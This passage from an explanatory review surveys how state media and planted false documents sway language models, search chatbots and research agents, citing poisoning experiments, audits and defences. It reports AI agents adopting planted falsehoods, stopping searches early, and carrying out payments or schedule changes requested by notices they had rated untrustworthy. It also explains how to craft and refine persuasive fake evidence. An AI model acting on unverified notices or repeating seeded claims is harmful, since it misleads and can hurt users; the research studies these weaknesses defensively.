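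They compared about 730,000 of these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text drawn largely from the web. More than 3.1 million documents in it, or 1.64 percent, shared long stretches of wording with the articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had reached the collection through other pages.

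Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorized. They gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news and ordinary web text had the same effect, but a weaker one. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. After training on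 64,000 scripted articles, it described China as a democracy.

This experiment is the study's best evidence of cause and effect, but it exaggerates how much exposure a model would normally have to such articles. Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese text, and the new articles were all added together at the end of its training. In a commercial model's training data, they would be mixed with far more text from other sources.

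The evidence on commercial models is less direct. If state media influences them, they should answer more favourably to China's government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to Chinese and English prompts, all shown in the same language and without labels. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose that answer no more often than chance. The pattern also held for questions from real users.

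Chinese text might be more favourable to China for reasons unrelated to state control, so Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries where at least 70 percent of their language's speakers live. The less free a country's media, the more the models favoured its government when answering in its own language. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for 38 countries with the much newer GPT-5.5, so the finding wasn't limited to the models of 2023 and 2024.

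The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues write that none of their six studies is decisive alone. The studies also measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were true. Together, though, they are good evidence that text repeated across many websites can affect a model's answers without its developers intending it.

A private propagandist could not easily match this volume of text or control what other outlets publish. Waight and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest when an institution produces a large amount of consistently worded text in a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mainly in one country.

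## Chatbots with web search and research agents

The systems that Pan and colleagues tested in 2023 searched once and answered from the results. Current chatbots and research agents can search repeatedly and compare sources, but in controlled tests from July 2026, a single false document misled most of the tested agents more than half the time. Commercial chatbots fail less often in audits, partly because an auditor can't make a chatbot find a false page.

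### One false document in a long investigation

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave research agents 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, an existing set of research questions. For each task, they specified a false conclusion and had the model DeepSeek-V4 Pro write documents supporting it. One task asks how chemists should model an electric field around a catalyst when they don't know which way the molecule points. The false documents recommend an invented feature of a chemistry program and claim that it improves accuracy by at least 17.3 percent and that 92 percent of research groups in the field already use it.

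Each document had one of four styles and a supposed publisher of high, medium or low authority. With five publishers at each level, this allowed for

100 tasks × 4 styles × 3 levels × 5 publishers = 6,000 documents

The researchers kept 5,933 documents that five LLMs with web access agreed were misleading. People checked that all 100 conclusions were false.

Zhu and colleagues then added the documents to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each agent on three models. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. No reports failed without false documents, but an average of 54.7 percent failed when one was added. Adding more made little difference, with average failure rates of 61.0 percent for three documents and 58.3 percent for five.

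The zero result shows that the added documents caused the failures, but it is unsurprising, since no agent would invent the same chemistry feature on its own.

The researchers also varied the documents' features and the way the agents came across them, with up to three false documents in each run.

| What varied | Share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Style | Scientific paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
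| Publisher's authority | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Place in the search results | Top 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |
| Time of discovery | First search 40.5%, later searches 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |

Search rank had little effect, so an attacker would have to get a page into the ten results that the agent saw, but not to the top of them. The point at which the agent found the page mattered most, probably because an agent that finds a falsehood early goes on to read other sources that can displace it. An attacker can seldom control this, so the 85.5 percent figure is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

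News articles were less persuasive than papers or blogs. This may be because many of the tasks call for scientific or technical sources. News would be a normal source for an agent researching a council vote.

A more capable model was not reliably safer. Of the three models, the one in the middle on a general index of ability did best in both agents. To see where the differences came from, Zhu and colleagues split the failure rate into two factors:

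failure rate = share of tasks in which the agent found a false document × share of those tasks in which it adopted the conclusion

With the model Intern-S1-Pro, this gives 72.0% × 76.4% = 55.0% for WebThinker and 94.0% × 80.9% = 76.0% for DeerFlow. WebThinker did better with this model mostly because it found false documents less often. Once it had found one, it was misled nearly as often as DeerFlow.

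The same problem appeared in a commercial product, Gemini Deep Research, which adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports with one document and 54 percent with three. When the three came from publishers of low authority, the rate was 8 percent. However, the researchers couldn't alter Gemini's web search, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources. Gemini may give such files more weight than it would give the same text on an unknown website.

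### When the true answer takes more work

Many of Zhu and colleagues' false conclusions concern things that don't exist, so an agent could find little on the web that directly contradicted them. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests agents that have enough evidence to work out the right answer. Its 100 tasks use invented business records. One asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent can work this out by combining certificates with delivery records, and a separate set of records leads to the same answer. No true document states the answer outright. In the second version of each task, the researchers add one short document that states a wrong answer, which in this example means naming the wrong supplier.

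| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The last column covers only tasks that the model solved without the false document. Qwen3-32B lost the fewest points because it had solved few tasks to begin with.

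The agents' searches partly explain the collapse. GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in every task, but once the false document was available, it made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It found a complete set of records for 16 tasks, down from 45. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the true records directly, it solved all 100 tasks, and it still solved 91 when they included the false document. It could evidently reason from the records, but it often stopped searching before it had found them all.

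*DRNOISE* includes a mathematical model of this behaviour. In its simplest case, an agent has seen a false answer and needs m more searches to refute it. Before each search, it stops and accepts the answer with probability s. The probability that it ends up giving the false answer is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

If an agent has a 20 percent chance of stopping before each search and has five searches left, it has a 67 percent chance of stopping before it uses them all. Allowing it more searches would not help in that case.

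The tasks favour the false answer, which is stated in one sentence, whereas the true answer has to be pieced together from several documents. Real questions are often easier. For instance, the council's minutes would directly state the result of the library vote. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer just as directly as the false one, GPT-5.4 solved 63 tasks instead of 12. But it still gave the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it had originally solved.

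The false document's apparent source made some difference here too. GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 84.0 percent of solved tasks when the document looked like a trade publication's review and on 54.3 percent when it looked like a hesitant, anonymous forum post. Presenting the document as an official audit report did not raise the rate further.

### Telling agents to check

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. The first adds an instruction to the user's question for the agent to treat what it retrieves as unverified, and to rely on an important claim only if a primary source or independent reliable sources support it. In the other, a second agent running on the same model checks the finished report. It picks out the main claims and searches for evidence on each. It keeps the claims it can support, corrects those the evidence contradicts, and qualifies or removes the rest.

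| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion (range across three models) |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37–57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The combination worked best for two of the models. For Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 62 percent with the combination, 57 with the instruction alone and 58 with the check alone. Zhu and colleagues point out that the second agent searched the same polluted collection, so it could find the false documents again and take them as support. The gap could also be due to chance, since with 100 reports a rate near 60 percent has a standard error of about 5 points. The tests measured only how often the false conclusion survived, not how many true claims the checks weakened or removed.

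All three models were among the five that had screened the documents, and the researchers kept only documents that all five classified as misleading. A model could therefore reject a document when asked about it and accept the same document during a research task. Because of this selection, the screening results don't show that the models always recognize misleading documents.

In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 correct answers to 28. Two more specific instructions, which told the model to distinguish summaries from underlying records, raised the score to 67 and 64. But these were tailored to the attack, and a user who doesn't know what form a falsehood will take can't write such a precise warning.

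### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard has audited commercial chatbots regularly since July 2024. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, it picks ten false claims from its database and writes three prompts about each. An "innocent" prompt asks neutrally about the claim. A "leading" prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for details. A "malign" prompt tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards. NewsGuard counts an answer as false if it repeats the claim, even if it also urges caution.

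NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports the best-known result, that chatbots repeated false claims in 18 percent of answers in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. For comparison, MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the counts for July 2024. Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) gives them for June 2025, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives them for July 2025.

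| Month | Repeated the claim | Did not answer | Debunked it | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The last column leaves out the prompts that the chatbots declined, and it shows no clear trend. August 2024 was an unusually good month and August 2025 an unusually bad one. Chatbots also debunked more claims in 2025 than in 2024, because they had largely stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges this in its press release, reporting that the combined rate of false answers and refusals fell from 49 to 35 percent. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than a refusal.

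The small number of claims makes the monthly rates unstable. If all 300 answers in an audit of ten chatbots were independent, the standard error of a 35 percent rate would be

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 300) = 0.028

or about 3 points. But the answers concern only ten claims, and a claim that fools one chatbot is likely to fool others. If the chatbots always succeeded or failed together on a claim, the audit would in effect contain ten observations, with a standard error of

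√(0.35 × 0.65 / 10) = 0.15

or 15 points. The true figure lies somewhere between. The rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025 alone, too fast for a gradual decline in the chatbots to be a likely explanation.

Results for individual chatbots are even less certain, because each was tested with only 30 prompts. According to Euronews (2025), the rates of false answers in August 2025 ranged from 10 percent for Claude to 57 percent for Inflection's Pi. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate rose from 7 to 17 percent in a year, which is a change from two false answers to five.

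NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28 percent across 11 chatbots for January 2026. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May, but its public summary for that month gives no rate.

### Leading and malign prompts

The overall rate in NewsGuard's audit combines two risks, that a chatbot will mislead honest users and that it will help propagandists. A chatbot that answered every sincere question correctly but wrote every fake a propagandist requested would score 33 percent. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends combining the two because real users include people with agendas and people who want to spread propaganda. That is a good reason to test all three prompts, but not to combine the results into one rate.

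Any test should include leading prompts, since many people ask questions that contain a mistake. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes how Mirac Suzgun and James Zou measured the effect of such prompts. In February 2026 they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news, in six languages. The best chatbots answered more than nine in ten correctly. The researchers then changed one detail in some of the English questions, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models had scored 88 to 96 percent on ordinary questions, but on the altered ones Grok 4 scored 70 percent and GPT-5 scored 19 percent.

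Models that noticed a false premise did not always answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of the false premises but answered only 55 percent of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59 percent, but its searches often found the right facts anyway.

Most mistakes on the ordinary questions came from retrieval. In 39 percent of the wrong answers, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in 33 percent it had answered from a different source on a similar subject. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer. But Suzgun and Zou didn't plant any false articles, so their result doesn't show how a chatbot chooses between a true article and a false one.

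### Chatbots, search links and AI summaries

In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard ran a test without malign prompts. As Huo describes it, they took 15 false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025 and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

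On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the narratives. NPR counted a debunk only if the answer challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed to meet this standard when asked about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. A pro-Russian video had imitated the magazine *Le Point*, so Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine, which had never reported it. Its first warning that no government had confirmed the story came in the sixth paragraph.

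NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which most audits don't do. Here it counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. A page of search results failed if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search links, while the AI summaries that appear above the links failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which they appeared.

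Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. The objection about context is somewhat valid against the strict definition of a debunk, but less so against the comparison with search links, because that comparison left out partly correct answers. Google is right that the questions were unusual, so the test estimates how chatbots respond when someone asks about state propaganda, but is weak evidence of how often people receive a false answer in everyday use.

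### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact's trial is a closer test of how models handle new falsehoods, because its reporters ask about each claim before the fact-check exists. They word the question neutrally and ask it again after the fact-check is published. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. Full Fact does not give the total number of answers, so the error rate is unknown.

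Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos, but some involved text. When asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports. It then added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Another answer invented statements by the City of York Council about flags.

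Publishing a fact-check often helped models correct their answers. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window corrected itself, as did those that had misidentified a Green Party campaign video. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to correct their answers about a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II mission, while two other Gemini models repeated the mistake. Grok also corrected a false quotation that it had attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but wrongly denied in the same answer that he was the mayor.

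Google and OpenAI both objected that Full Fact had used the models through a developer interface, which differs from the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tested them. The objection about the interface is reasonable. Google's retest is weaker evidence because it came after Full Fact had contacted the company, when fact-checks of the claims were already online.

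### Why laboratory results are worse

The two factors in Zhu and colleagues' formula, finding a false document and adopting its conclusion, help to explain the gap between these audits and the controlled tests. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, provide rough equivalents from the field. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Manchester and from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 34 answers cited a site in the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, and four of those used it to support a false claim:

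(34 / 416) × (4 / 34) = 8.2% × 11.8% = 1.0%

The equivalent for WebThinker with Intern-S1-Pro was 72.0% × 76.4% = 55.0%. Both factors were far lower in the field. The comparison is loose because a chatbot may read a page without citing it, and because the count of 21 answers (5 percent) that supported a false claim includes claims from any source.

The first factor differs because researchers in the laboratory put the false document among the search results themselves, whereas a page on the open web has to compete with everything else a search engine has indexed.

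Adoption was probably lower because the chatbots had better evidence against the claims. No news outlet or fact-checker has written about an invented chemistry feature or supplier, but the claims in an audit are usually prominent enough for NewsGuard or a newspaper to have investigated them. Chatbots can find those articles, and a model may also have learned from them in training. NewsGuard says that people who repeat its audits later get different results partly because new debunks have appeared. For example, when a writer for UTS (2025) tried two of NewsGuard's old prompts in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both claims and linked to fact-checkers.

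Audits probably understate the risk from a story that is a few hours old or too obscure for fact-checkers, while laboratory tests overstate the risk from well-known propaganda. The false report about the Port Ellery library more closely resembles the laboratory cases, because few other pages discuss the vote and a search for it is likely to find the developer's article.

### Deliberate seeding or data voids?

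Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat propaganda. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, argues that much of it results from propagandists deliberately publishing falsehoods in bulk so that AI systems will pick them up, a practice she and others call "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's claims in a third of their answers. As evidence of intent, Sadeghi quotes John Mark Dougan, who told a meeting in Moscow that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". She also reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian disinformation, citing other unreliable sources instead.

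Alyukov and colleagues think data voids, gaps in reliable coverage, explain the pattern better, whether or not anyone planned them. They expected successful seeding to produce Pravda citations for all kinds of questions. Instead, all 34 citations came in response to very specific prompts, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to ones the researchers had based on Pravda stories. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for treating claims that a chatbot flagged as disinformation as if the chatbot had endorsed them.

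Alyukov and colleagues offer good evidence against widespread manipulation, though it comes from one day, 13 prompts and models that have since been replaced. Their evidence against deliberate seeding is weaker, because a propagandist could target data voids. They consider this unlikely in Pravda's case, since the network republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. But an operator who floods every topic will also fill the voids, without having to know where they are.

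An invented event also creates its own data void. In January 2025 Russian state media reported that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Denmark's military denied that any such instructor existed. Someone had planted the story deliberately, and it reached chatbots through the data void. Before the denial, no reliable source had a reason to write about him, so a chatbot that searched for his name could find only the false story and pages about other people.

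Others have also combined the two explanations. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) writes that hostile states may be trying to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. Ridl, an online journal about Russia, considers the findings of Alyukov and colleagues compatible with NewsGuard's.

According to Huo, a working paper by Morgan Wack, who led the study of DC Weekly, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that including fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

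This balance fits the results for different languages better than a shortage of text does. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots repeated a false claim or failed to answer more than half the time in Russian and Chinese, although neither language lacks web pages. Sadeghi attributes these results to weak press freedom, less fact-checking and a large amount of state-affiliated content. In smaller languages, such as Finnish and Danish, she blames a shortage of reliable pages, which makes it easy for Pravda's translations to fill the gap.

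The remaining disagreement is mostly about effect. Dougan's remarks are direct evidence that at least one operator wants to influence AI systems, but not that his articles, or Pravda's, have changed many answers. To measure that, researchers could compare false claims that a network has republished in bulk with similar claims that it has ignored, matching them by how many reliable pages discuss each one:

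effect of seeding = P(chatbot repeats a seeded claim) − P(chatbot repeats a matched, unseeded claim)

If the difference were close to zero, the original falsehood and the lack of reliable coverage would explain the failures, and the millions of copies would have contributed little. A large difference would support NewsGuard's view, even if it appeared only on obscure topics.

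## Why people and machines are persuaded by different things

Most people would find the REIT list about Anthony Fauci's vaccine target odd, yet Pan and colleagues' QA systems gave fewer correct answers with it than with any of the articles. This suggests that people and machines respond to different features of a text. A sober tone, the form of a news report and agreement with existing opinions all make a false article more credible to people. Within a QA system, the retriever and the reader model may also respond to different features from each other.

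### Relevance and credibility

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied the reader model. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find web pages on both sides. They then gave a model one paragraph for each side, told it to use only those texts, and recorded its answer. They call the result a paragraph's win rate:

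win rate = comparisons in which the model gives the paragraph's answer / all comparisons with opposing paragraphs

The test covered five models, using 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs for LLaMA-2 Chat. For every model except GPT-4, the closer a paragraph's embedding was to the question's, the more often the model's answer agreed with that paragraph. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference.

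Wan and colleagues also had an LLM edit the paragraphs, and compared each edit with a control edit that only thanked the audience for reading. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered the win rate, although research on web credibility finds that people value these features. Edits that tied the text to the question raised the win rate substantially, even when they only added an opening line naming the question.

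A model that ignores an added reference isn't necessarily making a mistake, since an LLM wrote the reference and the model couldn't look it up. A more important limitation is that the models were given no web address, date or publisher, which a careful person would check early on.

Models do respond to a source when they can see it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality. They measured how much naming the sources changed the model's probability of choosing table A:

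source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

If attributing A to a government agency and B to a social media user raises the probability that a model chooses A from 0.5 to 0.7, its preference for the agency is 0.2. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. All 13 preferred newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that research agents adopted more false conclusions from authoritative publishers.

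However, repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. The repetition makes the REIT list look odd to people, and a careful person would not count ten versions of a sentence as ten pieces of evidence.

Models that process images also respond to familiar brands. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) measured the credibility such models assigned to screenshots of real news sites. The *New York Times* scored +5.69 and Reuters +5.21, while the *Sun* scored −3.56. Across models, the author's name and the page's format mostly had no significant effect. A forged page under a trusted outlet's name may therefore influence both people and machines, but an invented byline probably has little effect on a machine.

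### Do retrievers prefer machine-written text?

A false article written by an LLM might also have an advantage in retrieval, even if nobody designed it for a machine. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had LLMs rewrite scientific abstracts and Wikipedia passages without changing their meaning, then ran searches over the originals and rewrites together. Neural retrievers tended to rank the LLM's version higher, a tendency Dai and colleagues call source bias. Rerankers showed a stronger bias.

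Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced this result with four retrievers, but found that it depends on training. They used a ranking score that is roughly the percentage of questions for which a relevant passage came first. They calculated it separately for human text (H) and LLM text (L), and expressed the gap relative to the average of the two:

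relative difference = (H − L) / ((H + L) / 2) × 100%

A retriever called ANCE scored 15.3 for human abstracts and 24.7 for LLM-rewritten ones, a relative difference of −47 percent. Negative numbers mean that the retriever favoured LLM text. The next table shows two other retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a dataset developers commonly use to train retrievers.

| Retriever | Abstracts, before | Abstracts, after | Wikipedia, before | Wikipedia, after |
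|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9% | −25.5% | +17.7% | −22.6% |
| E5 | −117.2% | −37.7% | +51.0% | −17.2% |

Before this training, the direction of the bias varied. Afterwards both retrievers favoured LLM text on both collections.

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on passages labelled as relevant favoured LLM text on almost every dataset, while general-purpose embedding models gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues trace the bias to the labelled passages, which tend to be more predictable and to use more specific words than the rest of the collection. LLM text has the same traits, so a retriever that learns to treat them as signs of relevance also favours LLM text.

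Dai and colleagues suggested that LLM text benefits from its low perplexity (high predictability), and *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this explanation, which now looks incomplete. When Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' own networks, it agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance. Huang and colleagues found correlations of about −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and retrieval scores. Low perplexity is at most one of several traits that retrievers pick up in training.

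Retrievers that match words are less of a concern, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). But they favoured LLM-written text when an LLM had also rephrased the question, which matters for chatbots that write their own search queries.

The bias gives a propagandist a real but uncertain advantage, because these experiments compared two versions of the same content. A false article competes with true articles that have different content and may match the question better or worse. The bias would help most when the false and true articles are otherwise about equally relevant.

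### People and models with the same search engine

Most experiments on human readers gave them an article and no way to check it, while most experiments on QA systems involved no people. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) gave people and QA systems the same questions and the same search engine.

The researchers had GPT-5 generate four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, 43 percent of which were designed to have low credibility. They removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587. The search engine combined BM25 with a dense retriever and returned ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. A model could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds. The researchers warned it that sources might contain errors or fabrications and told it to compare several.

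In the second condition, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search's results and left the true articles in place. One question is about the maximum penalty for violating an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article, on a low-credibility site, gives $8.7 million, cites a nonexistent compliance review and dismisses the correct figure as a common reporting error.

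Each model tried every question ten times in each condition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the results for people in the last row.

| | Without the false article | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

The false article hardly changed how much the models searched. GPT-5 made an average of 6.45 searches and page views per question without it and 6.61 with it. In one typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90 percent confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. More searching would not have prevented those errors, because GPT-5 already had the evidence it needed.

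The models' stated confidence was also high when their answers were wrong, so a user couldn't have relied on it to spot the bad answers.

The comparison with people is less precise than it looks in the table. It used 50 questions from one world, so the fall from 98 to 93 percent is a difference of two or three questions. The participants knew that the world was fictional and that some articles might be plausible but false. Participants also answered each question in both conditions, in varying order. If the same person answered both times, some would have seen the true evidence before the false article, an advantage the models didn't have. Shah and Ozgur present the human result only as a check that the questions could be answered.

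Even so, these problems can't easily explain a gap of 75 points between people and GPT-5. People could compare sources here, and they evidently did so better than the models. The gap doesn't show that people found the false article less convincing on first reading. In the experiments where they couldn't look anything up, they often failed to recognise false news.

The invented worlds prevent the models from answering from memory, but their machine-written articles may be more uniform than the real web. The models also worked from one short prompt, without the extra instructions and checking tools that a commercial product may have. All six are OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. The weakness persisted in the next generation, though. In *DRNOISE*, a single false document eliminated most of GPT-5.4's correct answers.

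### Does the top position matter?

Shah and Ozgur suggest that the models relied too heavily on the first result. They call this a hypothesis, because they never placed the false article anywhere else. Their experiment shows that one false article at the top is enough to cause the collapse, but it doesn't show whether the article has to be at the top.

This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that rank within the results made little difference to research agents. In both experiments, the agent saw the false document among its results and often accepted its claims. If the finding carries over to *Synthetic Web*, the same article would have done nearly as much damage there in eighth place.

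The effect of search result order may not carry over from one task to another. An agent writing a long report is likely to open many results, so their order matters less, while an agent answering a short question may stop after the first page that contains an answer. Repeating Shah and Ozgur's experiment with the false article in each of the ten positions would settle this.

### Fabricated evidence that improves with each draft

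An attacker can also supply evidence for a false claim and revise that evidence until it looks sound. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write three short comments supporting each claim, then criticise their authenticity and rewrite them over several rounds. For the claim that a solar eclipse will disrupt mobile phones, the first comment began as an offhand remark by someone who expected to be offline that day. After three rounds, it had become a report of a Chilean television segment with local astronomers.

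A model then rated its belief in the claim from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or less counted as correctly rejecting it. The main dataset has 4,800 false claims that GPT-4.1 wrote from real news articles. The researchers also tested 250 real pieces of misinformation, all of which GPT-4.1 had recognised as false.

| Evidence shown with the real misinformation | GPT-5's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.960 |
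| First draft | 0.940 |
| After one round of revision | 0.636 |
| After two rounds | 0.588 |
| After five rounds | 0.544 |

GPT-5 rejected 240 of the 250 claims without evidence and 147 after two rounds of revision. The first round did most of the damage.

Over three rounds on the main dataset, the average comment grew from 23 words to 51. The share with a date or time rose from 4 to 44 percent, and the share naming one of five well-known news organisations rose from 1 to 27 percent. This only appears to conflict with the 2024 finding that added references did not help, because the two experiments differed. In the 2024 experiment, every paragraph was paired with an opposing one and was already ordinary web writing. Here the model's input contained evidence for one side only, and the revisions turned casual remarks into something like news reports.

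Step-by-step reasoning did not protect the models. After three rounds, Qwen-turbo's average belief score on the hardest claims was 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without it. Wan, Wu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model builds on the premises it receives, so consistent false evidence can lead it further towards the false conclusion.

This evidence appealed to people too. Two experts in misinformation detection rated 200 of the comments without using a search engine and judged 89.5 percent at least moderately credible. The same revisions can therefore make a text more convincing to both people and machines.

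Every claim was false, as in Chen and Shu's experiment with human evaluators. The results therefore show how easily one-sided evidence changes a model's rating, but not whether the model can still tell fabricated from real evidence.

### Distrusting a notice and acting on it

A low belief score would be reassuring if models acted on it. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 196 false notices that asked for passwords, payments or changes to schedules and other arrangements. Each had a genuine counterpart from the same fictional organisation. A model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A simulated user then asked it to do what the notice requested, using simulated tools such as a payment service or a calendar. Another condition omitted the rating.

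| Model | Acted on false notices, after rating them | Acted on those it had rated 3 or lower | Acted on false notices, no rating | Acted correctly on genuine notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 63% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 73% | 91% | 99% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 67% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 27% | 48% | 89% |

The models often acted on notices they had just rated as untrustworthy. Asking for a rating still reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average, so a safety test that begins by asking for one may make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

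Adding signs of a scam, which ought to alert a human reader, lowered the credibility ratings by almost one point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. The wording of the user's request had a much larger effect. When the user forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54 percent of their previous level, and correct actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion.

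Much of the behaviour therefore comes from obeying the user rather than being persuaded by the notice. Compliance also depends on the type of action. Gemini refused every false request for a password or payment but carried out 48 percent of the ones about schedules and other arrangements, even though it rated the credibility of those requests at only 1.70 on average.

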